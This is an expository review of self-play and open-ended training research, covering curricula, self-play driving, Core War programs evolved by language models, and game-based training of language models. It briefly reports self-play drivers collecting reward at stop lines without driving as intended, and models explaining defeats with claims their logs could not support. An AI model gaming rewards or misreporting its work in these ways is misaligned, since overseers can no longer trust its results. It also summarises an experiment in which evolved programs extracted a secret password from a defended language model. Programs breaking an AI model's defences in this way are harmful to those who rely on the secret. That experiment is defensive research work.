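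To find tasks of the right difficulty, Bauer and colleagues kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of future reward were most wrong. They measured this with the same error that TD-Gammon learned from. If an agent expects 10 points, then earns 1 and expects another 12, its error is 3, ignoring a small discount for future rewards. Training on these tasks worked much better than training on random ones. The selected tasks also became more complex as AdA improved, so it had an automatic curriculum without an opponent.

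AdA scored higher on over 80% of the test tasks when it had more tries. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as people over a few tries, though people could solve some tasks that it couldn't. One of these involved using one object to move another, which AdA had rarely needed to do in training.

Bauer and colleagues then varied the size of the network, the length of its memory and the tasks it trained on. They scored each agent relative to a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks.

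| What increased | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million adjustable numbers | Higher scores, especially on the harder tasks and after several tries |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially after several tries |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger network |
| Network size, with every task in an empty room | From 6 million | Higher scores up to 42 million, then lower |

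Within the range tested, the shortfall from a full score was roughly a power law in the size of the network. If *y* is the score as a fraction of the maximum and *N* is the size, then

1 − y = C/N^b,

where *C* and *b* are constants. As an illustration, if a tenfold increase in size halves the shortfall, a score of 60% rises to 80%, then to 90% after another tenfold increase, and then to 95%. Each step brings half as much as the one before. In Hex, by contrast, each doubling of computing power brought the same advantage until play was perfect, because a contest rewards the lead. Solitary tasks stop paying as the agent approaches a full score, so they can keep rewarding greater ability only if harder ones keep arriving.

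The empty-room result suggests that the environment can impose such a limit. The room had the same kinds of goals, rules and objects as before, and about as many tasks, but no landscape to navigate. With varied landscapes, larger networks kept doing better, up to at least 75 million adjustable numbers. However, the two sets of networks had started by imitating different teachers, which may explain part of the difference. The learning method can also impose a limit, since without any teacher, a network with 265 million adjustable numbers did worse than one with 23 million.

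Bauer and colleagues suggest that settings with several agents could provide unlimited complexity, but they didn't test this with competing agents. AdA trained for about five weeks and was still improving when training ended. Its results show that varied tasks can reward greater ability without competition, but not whether adding opponents would have extended the gains.

### Worlds that change with the learner

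Researchers had already tried using the environment in place of a rival. Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. As *Enhanced POET* (2020) explains, the program starts with an easy course and an untrained walker. When a walker does well enough, the program randomly changes its course to create new ones. It keeps only courses that are neither too hard for all the walkers nor too easy for any of them, and trains a separate walker on each. From time to time, it tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

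POET solved courses that walkers couldn't learn by training on them directly or by practising on increasingly difficult versions. Swapping walkers between courses was essential, because a course often required a skill that a walker had learned on a different one. However, the program could change only the roughness of the ground and the size of gaps and obstacles. *AI-GAs* (2019) concedes that this was too simple to produce tremendous diversity, so the possible courses, like the objects in the hide-and-seek arena, limited what could evolve.

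In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues reintroduced competition by replacing the random changes with a designer that learned. A designer that earned points whenever the learner failed would build mazes with no exit, so they added a second solver and rewarded the designer for how far it outscored the learner. In a maze with no exit, both solvers score zero and the designer earns nothing. The designer therefore does best with mazes that the second solver can solve and the learner can't yet.

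### New to whom?

The hope behind all these systems is open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. AdA's training seems to have met this standard for the five weeks it ran, since an observer would have kept seeing new abilities and could have learned to anticipate them. Nobody knows whether it would have kept meeting the standard if it had run longer.

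One objection to the definition is that whether a system meets it depends on the observer. To an observer who can't follow Go, the moves of an improving program may soon look like noise, while an expert keeps learning from them. Hughes and colleagues accept this and note that the claim becomes objective, and therefore testable, once someone specifies the observer. They suggest measuring how well people can predict the system, or using language models as judges. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

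Under this definition, a system stops being open-ended when its observer can no longer learn from it, even if it is still improving. This may happen quite early when humans observe superhuman systems. Hughes and colleagues also point out that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A program like AlphaGo could keep inventing Go openings forever without discovering anything about chess. The definition therefore addresses whether new challenges keep arising, but not whether the ability is general or whether anyone gains much from it.

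### Traffic made of copies

Driving is a different test of self-play because other drivers aren't really opponents. Each driver wants to get somewhere, and a collision is bad for everyone involved. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driver entirely among simulated road users controlled by the same network, using no human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, the ten days of training reported in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) amount to about 10,000 years of driving. The simulated traffic covered 1.6 billion km in that time.

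The resulting driver set new records on three independent benchmarks. In recorded real-world scenarios, it did better among human drivers than the previous best system, although its training included no human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulation. By then, it can't have had much left to learn about avoiding collisions from traffic made up of its own copies.

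*TerraZero* (2026), a system with procedurally generated streets, applies Sutskever's reasoning to traffic, which is supposed to get harder as the drivers improve. This is doubtful, since good drivers can be easier to share a road with than bad ones. If all the other cars give way, a driver that pushes in never learns that pushing in is dangerous.

A team that planned to use self-play drivers in Tartu, Estonia, had a similar problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the team's drivers relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and found ways to collect reward at the stop lines of traffic lights without driving as intended. The drivers handled junctions without collisions in the team's own test scenarios, but they did worse than Gigaflow's driver on two standard benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax.

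*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* comes closest to separating the effect of rivals from the effect of variety. In it, driving agents trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, then drove both among other self-play agents and among cars that followed a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. More training didn't close the gap in collision rates between the two kinds of traffic, whether the reward was simple or detailed. The wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues trained also did badly against unfamiliar opponents, in their case agents from a separate training run.

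The same study credits Gigaflow's success to varied rewards. Gigaflow's drivers received different reward weights during training, so a single network learned many driving styles and had to cope with all of them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from a controlled test, because Gigaflow also used different maps and a different amount of training.

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers can also develop habits unlike people's and then fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Two conventions can be equally safe when everyone follows the same one, but drivers following different ones can crash, for instance if each expects the other to yield. A driver that practises only with copies of itself can't learn which convention people use. *SPACeR* therefore rewards drivers for behaving as a model of human driving predicts. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like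 autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human data to self-play.

Some of the skill carries over to real images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance kept rising in proportion to the amount of training. After some adjustment to how they processed images, the agents also drove robustly on benchmarks built from real-world observations.

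Newer systems make the other road users more varied too. Gigaflow's cars, pedestrians and cyclists all move by the same equations and choose destinations the same way, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving. Researchers could measure how much varied rivals contribute by training one driver in such mixed traffic and another among identical cars, on the same streets and for the same time, then testing both in traffic that neither has encountered.

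## Programs that fight in Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, short programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. The programs can in principle carry out any computation, so nobody can list in advance all the tricks a rival might use. The game therefore has no obvious end point, unlike driving, where an agent that almost never crashes has little left to learn from traffic, however varied. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve such programs against a growing set of their predecessors.

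### How the game works

Players call the programs warriors and write them in Redcode, a small language made for the game. The simulated memory, or core, is a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator puts the warriors at random places in the core, then executes one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can split into many processes running in different places. A process stops when it executes a DAT instruction, and a warrior dies when its last process stops.

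Programs and data share the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code or its own. A. K. Dewdney, who introduced the game, wrote a warrior called Dwarf with only four instructions. The first adds 4 to a pointer, the second copies a DAT to the cell the pointer indicates, and the third jumps back to the first. The fourth is the DAT itself. After 2,000 loops, or 6,000 turns, Dwarf has bombed every fourth cell in the core, so it has hit any program that is at least four instructions long and stays in one place. Other warriors copy themselves to new places faster than their opponent can destroy them, or scan the core to find it before they strike.

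Strictly speaking, the game has a ceiling. A computer needs unlimited memory to run every possible computation, and this one has 8,000 cells. Kumar and colleagues also limited warriors to 100 instructions and battles to 80,000 steps. The number of possible warriors is therefore finite, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in battles between two. But 16 basic operations alone allow 16^100, or about 10^120, sequences of 100 instructions, and each instruction can also contain numbers. As in Go, the ceiling may be too high to affect a learner.

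### Breeding a champion

The algorithm is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology. It starts with one warrior and evolves a second to fight it. In the next round it evolves a third to fight both, and so on. Each round's champion stays unchanged and becomes an opponent in all later rounds.

Within a round, the search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a warrior at random from a grid of those it has found so far.
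2. A language model receives the warrior's code and a short Redcode manual, and changes the code in a way that might improve it.
3. The new warrior fights all the earlier champions at once, in 20 battles with different starting places.
4. The algorithm files the new warrior in the grid according to how many processes it started and how much of the core it used. If another warrior already occupies that square, the one with the higher score stays.

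The grid protects unusual warriors, because each competes only with others that behave similarly. A poor warrior can therefore survive long enough for a later change to make it strong. When Kumar and colleagues reduced the grid to a single square, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points over its *T* steps. At each step the surviving warriors share *N*/*T* points equally, so a warrior's score is

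F = Σ N/(T n_t),

where the sum covers the steps at which it is alive and *n_t* is the number of warriors alive at step *t*. Suppose one of two warriors dies after 20,000 of 80,000 steps. Both have earned 0.25 by then, and the survivor earns another 1.5, so it wins by 1.75 to 0.25. If the loser had lasted 60,000 steps, the score would have been 1.25 to 0.75.

Losing programs are therefore rewarded for improving even when they have no chance of winning. This should help prevent the disengagement seen in simulated predators and prey. But a champion needs only the best total score in a battle against all its predecessors at once, so it might still lose to one of them in a duel. Stanley and Miikkulainen's dominant robots had to beat each earlier dominant robot separately.

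### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first bred specialists, each in a single round of 1,000 changes against one of 294 human-written warriors. Without any breeding, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of the human ones on average. After breeding, 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one specialist, and 96.3% (283 of 294) lost to or tied with at least one.

On average, however, a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the opponents. The search could nearly always find a program that beat or tied a known opponent, but that program usually lost to the others.

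The main experiment continued for many rounds in 96 separate runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. To measure progress, Kumar and colleagues tested champions in duels against 317 unseen human-written warriors. Average generality, their term for the share of these opponents that a champion beats or ties, rose over the rounds. One of the warriors they chose as examples beat 80% of the human-written ones and tied another 4%.

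This is global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, since the human-written warriors provide an independent test. It shows that a series of changing rivals can produce more than a collection of narrow solutions. Some of the gain may come from longer search, though, because later champions descend from many rounds of changes and the specialists from only one. Kumar and colleagues report no run of the same total length against a single fixed opponent.

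They also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to fight. Raising the number from one to ten reduced three-way cycles among the champions by 77%, which agrees with the case for population training. But generality also rose in runs where warriors fought only the latest champion, so avoiding cycles can't be the whole explanation. Even in those runs, each round's grid started with all the earlier champions, so the search could reuse their code.

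Here, "general" means only that a warrior does well against unfamiliar opponents under the same Core War rules. Nobody tested these warriors in a core of another size, and they can't do anything outside the game. The language model doesn't learn from the battles either, so it was no better at programming after 96 runs. The experiment supports the idea that competition produces new challenges, but it can't show that the resulting ability is useful elsewhere.

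### Similar results from different code

Champions from different runs also became more alike in their results. Kumar and colleagues listed each champion's scores against all 317 human-written warriors. As the rounds went on, these lists varied less between runs and changed less from one champion to the next within a run. The champions' code, however, remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately to do similar work.

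Change slows within each run partly because of the experiment's design, in which each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents, as in Rosin and Belew's hall of fame. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but they didn't expect runs with different starting points to become more similar.

That similarity has several possible causes. One is that strong warriors' scores have less room to differ, even when they fight differently, because a win always scores between 1 and 2, while the full range is 0 to 2. The champions still used visibly different strategies. All the runs also used the same language model, manual and grid, which may have led them to similar results. The trend fits the spinning-top theory, in which styles of play become fewer as skill rises, but it is weak and appears only when many runs are combined.

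Kumar and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to their main trends, which also suggests that progress slows. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of rounds brings the same gain. If generality rose by five percentage points between rounds 1 and 2, it would rise by five between rounds 10 and 20, and by five more between rounds 20 and 40.

This kind of curve has no built-in upper limit. In Hex, strength followed a similar curve until play was perfect. But generality can't exceed 100%, so a long enough run would need stronger opponents to show whether the warriors were still improving. The experiment ended before the champions stopped changing, and it didn't find the point where better play in Core War no longer brings an advantage.

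### Does a better designer breed better warriors?

These runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. Kumar and colleagues mention that larger models did not significantly improve results in preliminary experiments. If that holds up, a more intelligent designer helped very little here, while further rounds of selection still helped.

The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and its method gives a clever model few ways to use its intelligence. The model sees a warrior's code but not how its battles went, so it can't work out why the warrior lost. It mainly supplies changes that are more likely to work than random ones, and the battles then select the best.

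In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) gave their model more information. It received the programs of both sides and the result of their contest, then wrote a replacement for one of them. A model that works with whole ideas can switch from driving in circles to following a wave-shaped path, whereas the robots of the 1990s could change only through small adjustments. Larger changes could help a population leave a mediocre stable state, where no small change is an improvement.

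They tried three versions. One kept improving a single program on each side, another collected programs that differed from those it already had, and the third looked for programs that were both different and good. In the third version, the model judged whether each candidate program was really new. A candidate that wasn't had to beat the most similar program in the collection to replace it. Nobody had to choose the measures of difference in advance, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose theirs when they designed their grid.

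In Car Tag, a pursuit game, the programs used methods ranging from simple rules to looking ahead and learning from experience. The two versions that aimed for good play surpassed strong human-designed strategies. Dharna and colleagues also tried Gandalf, a game in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. The attacking programs broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the algorithm could then repair the weaknesses they had found. These results show that programs produced this way can beat human designs, but not that a more capable model would have produced better ones.

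### Stronger models and weaker ones

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by having eight language models compete as programmers in Core War and five other games. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, a model could issue up to 30 commands to study earlier results, edit its program and test it. Its program then fought the other model's program 1,000 times. Models couldn't see each other's code and had no memory beyond what they had written in their own files.

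In Core War, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rating of 1641 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 926, a gap at which the higher-rated model should win about 98% of tournaments. The ratings show which model usually wins but not by how much, because the tournament format exaggerates differences. A program that wins 52% of single battles would win about 89% of 1,000-battle rounds and almost every 15-round tournament.

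The models' ranking also depended on the game. GPT-5 came first in poker and fourth in Core War, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. The ranking varied even within Core War. In another set of tournaments between three of the models, GPT-5 won a larger share of rounds than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yang and colleagues then ranked 264 human-written Core War warriors from weakest to strongest and had each model work its way up the ranking. A model had seven rounds to adapt its program to each opponent, and its climb ended if it won too few rounds or lost the last one. They did the same with 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots on a grid. The table gives each model's best result from five attempts.

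| Model | Core War rating against other models | Highest human program beaten (of 264) | RobotRumble rating against other models | Highest human program beaten (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

The order of these four models is nearly the reverse of their order in the tournaments, though Yang and colleagues call the two sets of results broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini came last of all eight models in the Core War tournaments but got furthest against warriors written by people. With a fuller set of editing tools, it reached number 262.

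Models that did better against other models didn't necessarily do better against people. One reason may be that a climb ends at the first opponent a model can't beat, so a single bad match-up can cause a low score. Another may be that adapting to a fixed opponent takes different skills from competing with one that also adapts.

The results also complicate Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models remain far behind human experts. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against an expert's program. But GPT-5 mini beat the fifth-strongest Core War program on the list and, with the extra tools, it beat the third-strongest.

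It did so with up to seven rounds to prepare for each opponent, and its program didn't have to keep beating the ones it had already passed. This is much easier than writing one program that beats them all, as Kumar and colleagues' specialists show. Together they could counter nearly every human warrior, but each could counter only about a quarter. The models in *CodeClash* also date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

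### Do the models improve as they compete?

A model's share of wins doesn't show whether its programs are improving, since both sides change their programs between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won more often as tournaments went on and GPT-5 won less often, but GPT-5's programs might also have been improving, only more slowly.

Yang and colleagues take the models' results after a loss as evidence that they adapt poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, it won less than 15%, and every other model won less than 10%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because losses come mostly against stronger opponents. A model that always beat half its opponents and always lost to the rest would win half its rounds but never one that followed a loss, whether or not its programs were getting better.

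The models' working habits are clearer evidence. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, with human checks on a sample, and found that most models based their changes on earlier results or tests in less than 35% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about a fifth. Models often read the first lines of a battle record and then gave an explanation for the defeat that those lines couldn't support. The models in these tournaments therefore left much of the information from competition unused.

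In *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote programs to play chess, bridge, Texas hold'em and Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. After each of four rounds, every model could study all the others' programs and the match records. The researchers measured improvement by comparing each program with those from every round, not only with its current rivals.

A strong start didn't predict improvement. In chess, Claude 4 scored 0.90 out of 1 in the first round, but its later programs tended to be worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 0.25 in Gomoku but had the largest upward trend there among the models that used the same basic tools. Scores often went up and down as models replaced good programs with worse ones. On average, programs improved over the rounds in every game except chess, though a trend across four rounds can easily arise by chance.

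Fu and colleagues also ran Gomoku for seven rounds. Most of the improvement came before the fourth round, and most models then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the models' reasoning. If they are right, there was still more to learn from the rivals, but the models couldn't use it. Seven rounds in one game are too few to be sure, however, especially since the hide-and-seek agents found box surfing after a much longer pause.

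The models' scores also moved closer together in hold'em and bridge. Fu and colleagues think this happened because the weaker models copied successful programs. Copying can't explain the convergence in Core War, because those runs were separate.

Models often wrote worse programs when they could read their rivals' code. In the second round of Gomoku, only Claude 4 improved on its first program after studying both its own results and the other models' programs, while the other five did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.23 to 0.79 when it studied only its own results, but fell to 0.12 when it could also read its rivals' code. Fu and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted most of the models.

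## Language models trained on games against themselves

The language models in those contests wrote programs of varying quality, but their own networks never changed. Other researchers train a language model on the results of its own games, then test it on mathematics and reasoning, which it hasn't practised. If learning to win a simple game also makes a model better at algebra, competition has produced a more general ability than in most of the cases so far.

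### Three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games played in text: noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and each player sees one card and decides whether to bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources such as wood and gold without knowing what these are worth to the other player.

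One network plays both sides, and its instructions specify which role it has. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. It receives no reward until the game ends, when a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Training applies each side's result only to that side's turns, making everything it wrote, including the reasoning, more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

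The raw result is a poor guide if one role is easier than the other. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average *b* of the results for each role in each game, and compare every new result *R* with it:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b.

The advantage *A* sets the direction and size of the change to the network. Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, loses 20% and draws the rest. The averages settle near 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. *A* is then about 0.6 when the first player wins and 1.4 when the second player wins. For a draw, it is about −0.4 for the first player and 0.4 for the second.

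Without this correction, the model stopped reasoning. The text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 updates, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the correction, the text stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The game rewards only the result, so competition alone does not preserve the reasoning that researchers hope will transfer to other tasks.

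### What improved

After 400 updates, Liu and colleagues gave the models eight tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), and one covering many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The table shows average scores. A "base" model has only learned to continue text, while an "instruct" model has also learned to follow instructions.

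| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

Every model had a higher average after self-play than after imitation, though Llama did better after imitation on two of the mathematics tests. The gains were much smaller for the two models that weren't base models. One of those two had already been trained to reason at length before it played any games.

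Liu and colleagues also trained the smallest model against opponents that didn't learn. Training collapsed against a player that moved at random. The model improved for a while against two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and then levelled off. After 16 updates, the model that trained against Gemini hadn't won any of its measured games, so it had few successes to learn from. The model that trained by self-play won 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 updates earlier. This supports Sutskever's point that a copy of the model sets the right level of difficulty, at least at the start.

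By update 384, the model trained against Gemini was winning 62.5% of games against it, while the self-play model was winning 50.9% against its earlier version. Liu and colleagues take the 62.5% as a sign that the model was exploiting a fixed opponent, and the 50.9% as a sign that self-play still provided a challenge. But a player that improves will beat a fixed opponent more often even if it isn't exploiting any particular weakness, and a score near 50% against a recent copy doesn't show progress. The better evidence is that the self-play model did better on the outside tests.

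### Which game trained which skill

Liu and colleagues chose noughts and crosses to train spatial reasoning, Kuhn Poker for probability and Simple Negotiation for strategy. To check whether each game trained the intended skill, they trained a specialist in each and had the three compete at unfamiliar games. The noughts-and-crosses specialist won 56% of its games of Snake, a spatial game. The poker specialist won 91.7% at Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, and the negotiation specialist won 55.8% at Truth and Deception.

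This pattern nearly disappears against an outside opponent. When each specialist played Gemini-2.0-Flash, all three won 98–99% of games at Pig Dice, 26–28% at Snake and 80–83% at Truth and Deception. At Pig Dice and Truth and Deception, they had all improved greatly on the base model, but by about the same amount as each other.

Training on one game also produced most of the gain on the academic tests. Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest model's average score from 34.0% to 43.4%, about nine tenths of the gain from training on all three games.

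Liu and colleagues looked for habits that appear in both poker and mathematics, to explain why one might help with the other. A poker player with a jack who faces a bet can work through the options: folding loses one chip, while calling is certain to lose two. The trained model used the same approach on an equation with an unknown whole number *n*, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Late in training, an AI judge found such case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78% of the game transcripts but only 28% of the solutions.

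These figures show that the model reasons similarly in both settings, but not that it learned to do so from the games. People also solve equations case by case, so the model could have learned this from the large amount of human mathematics it was trained on before it played poker.

### An earlier word game

A year before SPIRAL, Cheng, Hu and colleagues tried a game that uses language more fully, described in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024). In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, but loses if the guess is wrong. The secret words come from the 50,000 most common in American English, so the conversations can be about almost anything.

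The two models couldn't reliably follow the rules at first, so they began by imitating games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play. In each round, a frozen copy of each model played both sides, and the model learned only from the winner's turns. The training also included ordinary questions and answers to preserve the models' general abilities.

| Model | Before training | After imitating GPT-4 | Imitation plus ordinary questions | After three rounds of self-play |
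|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 49.2 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Baichuan-2-13B | 54.2 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.8 |

The scores are geometric means over eight tests. The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since the self-play models were also trained on the ordinary questions. The contest added only 1.4 and 1.0 points in that comparison, and each round added less than the one before. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Baichuan's score fell slightly, from 59.0 to 57.8.

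Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games whose players aren't opponents. Its average was 47.8 after self-play at Twenty Questions and 48.8 after self-play at Guess My City, both below the untrained model's. This is some evidence that competition matters, but Guess My City also covers far fewer topics than Adversarial Taboo, which Cheng and colleagues give as the likely reason it failed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the lack of competition or the narrower range of topics was responsible.

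Training on single-player games can also make a model better at other tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on Sokoban or Tetris improved a model's performance on other games, planning problems and tasks in a simulated online shop. It also cites a study in which training on arcade games improved reasoning about images.

### Did the games teach reasoning?

A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail the test because it rambles, stops too early or puts its answer where the marking program can't find it. Any training that rewards complete, readable answers could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

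Several of SPIRAL's results support this. Before training, the smallest model did worse than random play against Gemini-2.0-Flash at noughts and crosses and Kuhn Poker. Bad strategy alone is unlikely to explain this in such simple games, so the model was probably making illegal or unreadable moves. Before training, Octothinker scored 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. After training it scored 33.8%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.8% to 49.3%. Noughts and crosses can't have taught it university subjects, so it must have become better at using what it already knew.

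Liu and colleagues gave the base models worked examples on some tests, which should have reduced this problem. They also argue that if reward merely brought out useful habits the model already had, games against a random player should have helped too. But that training collapsed, so we can't tell from it how much a model would gain from learning only to answer properly.

The way researchers test a base model can affect its score as much as the training does. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base without worked examples. It scored 65.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 73.4% in SPIRAL. After training with SPIRAL's published code, the model scored 71.0%, still below SPIRAL's figure for the untrained model.

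On the same eight tests, the average in this rerun rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, versus 10.5 in the original. Some of the difference may come from shorter training, since Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours per run and the original took about 200. Small tests also add noise, and one of the eight, the 2024 exam from a hard American school competition, has only 30 questions. The rerun model scored 10% on it, the same as the untrained model.

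Feng and colleagues think the problem is that a win rewards "King beats Queen" as much as a careful calculation of the odds. In their method, GPT-4 reads the games and gives the reasoning two marks. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops from turn to turn. The advantage becomes

φA + 0.2ψ.

If a win has an advantage of 0.6 and both marks are 1, the total is 0.8. If the reasoning relies entirely on tricks of the game and fails to develop or gets worse, both marks are 0 and the model learns nothing from the win. With this change, the average on the eight tests rose to 43.3%. Training on any single game gave between 40% and 42%, which again suggests that the choice of game matters little.

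The result supports the claim that winning alone is a weak guide to good reasoning. But the method is now a weaker test of competition, because the learner gets its standard of good reasoning from a stronger model.

### Separating the game from the teacher

The most informative controls come from *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to invent 26 new two-player games based on the three in SPIRAL. A different model wrote a second version of each game from the same description, and Li and colleagues rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different winners. Varying the rules, board size and notation produced 336 variants in 29 families.

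The models first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing against itself, then trained by playing against themselves. Other copies learned from the same amount of text, made up of Qwen3-32B's solutions to problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The table gives averages over 13 tests.

| Model | Before training | After imitating solutions to problems | After imitating the three SPIRAL games | Then self-play on those games | After imitating all 29 families | Then self-play on those families |
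|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from copying the teacher. Self-play then added 0.2 to 1.9 points on the three SPIRAL games and 0.3 to 2.8 on the larger collection. Li and colleagues seem to report the best score from each self-play run, which would make small gains look larger than they are.

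Mistral's average score didn't improve with SPIRAL's three games. After imitating the teacher's play, it was better at logical reasoning (76.5%, up from 70.0%) and slightly better at spatial tasks, but worse at mathematics and general knowledge. Its average fell slightly, and self-play didn't make up the loss. Yet Mistral gained more than ten points from the same teacher's solutions to ordinary problems. The overall gain that the Qwen models got from the three games therefore doesn't extend to every family of models.

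The smallest Qwen model benefited almost equally from copying games and copying ordinary problems, so it is hard to credit the contest itself with most of the gain. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the game transcripts and kept only the moves, that model's average fell to 28.8%, so the benefit didn't come just from learning to mark the final answer correctly. But this result doesn't rule out the broader formatting explanation, that a base model benefits from learning to reason at length before it answers.

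There is also evidence of real transfer. The smallest model scored 45.7% on mathematics after imitating play in the 29 families, compared with 40.6% after imitating solutions to ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and trading games helped because players had to do arithmetic to score their hands. The same model's largest gain from self-play on these games was 6.5 points, in logical deduction. It had already learned to write out its reasoning by then, so formatting is a less likely explanation for this gain.

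### More games or longer training

Liu and colleagues found that gains began to level off after extended training, and that longer training with the same method might add little. The games may be one limit. Noughts and crosses is a draw between competent players, and in Kuhn Poker each player holds one of three cards, so there isn't much strategy left to find. But the learning method could also be responsible, since reasoning scores can level off without the models reaching perfect play.

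On the larger collection of games, SPIRAL's method peaked within about 40 updates and then fell well below its starting point for most of the run. It keeps a separate average for each role in each variant, and with hundreds of variants, most of those averages come from very few games. Li and colleagues therefore set the baseline halfway between the average for the other games of the same variant in the current batch and a prediction from similar variants. If these were 0.5 and 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. They also subtracted a term for how good the player's position already was. Their method did better than SPIRAL's on all four models.

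Adding more kinds of game helped more than adding more games of the same kinds. With the number of transcripts held constant, the smallest model averaged 59.1% after imitating play from 4 families of games and 63.5% after imitating play from 23. With all 29 families, the average reached 62.3% after about 1,000 transcripts and hardly changed after that. XLand and self-play driving also showed that variety matters, though the results here come from the imitation stage and not from self-play.

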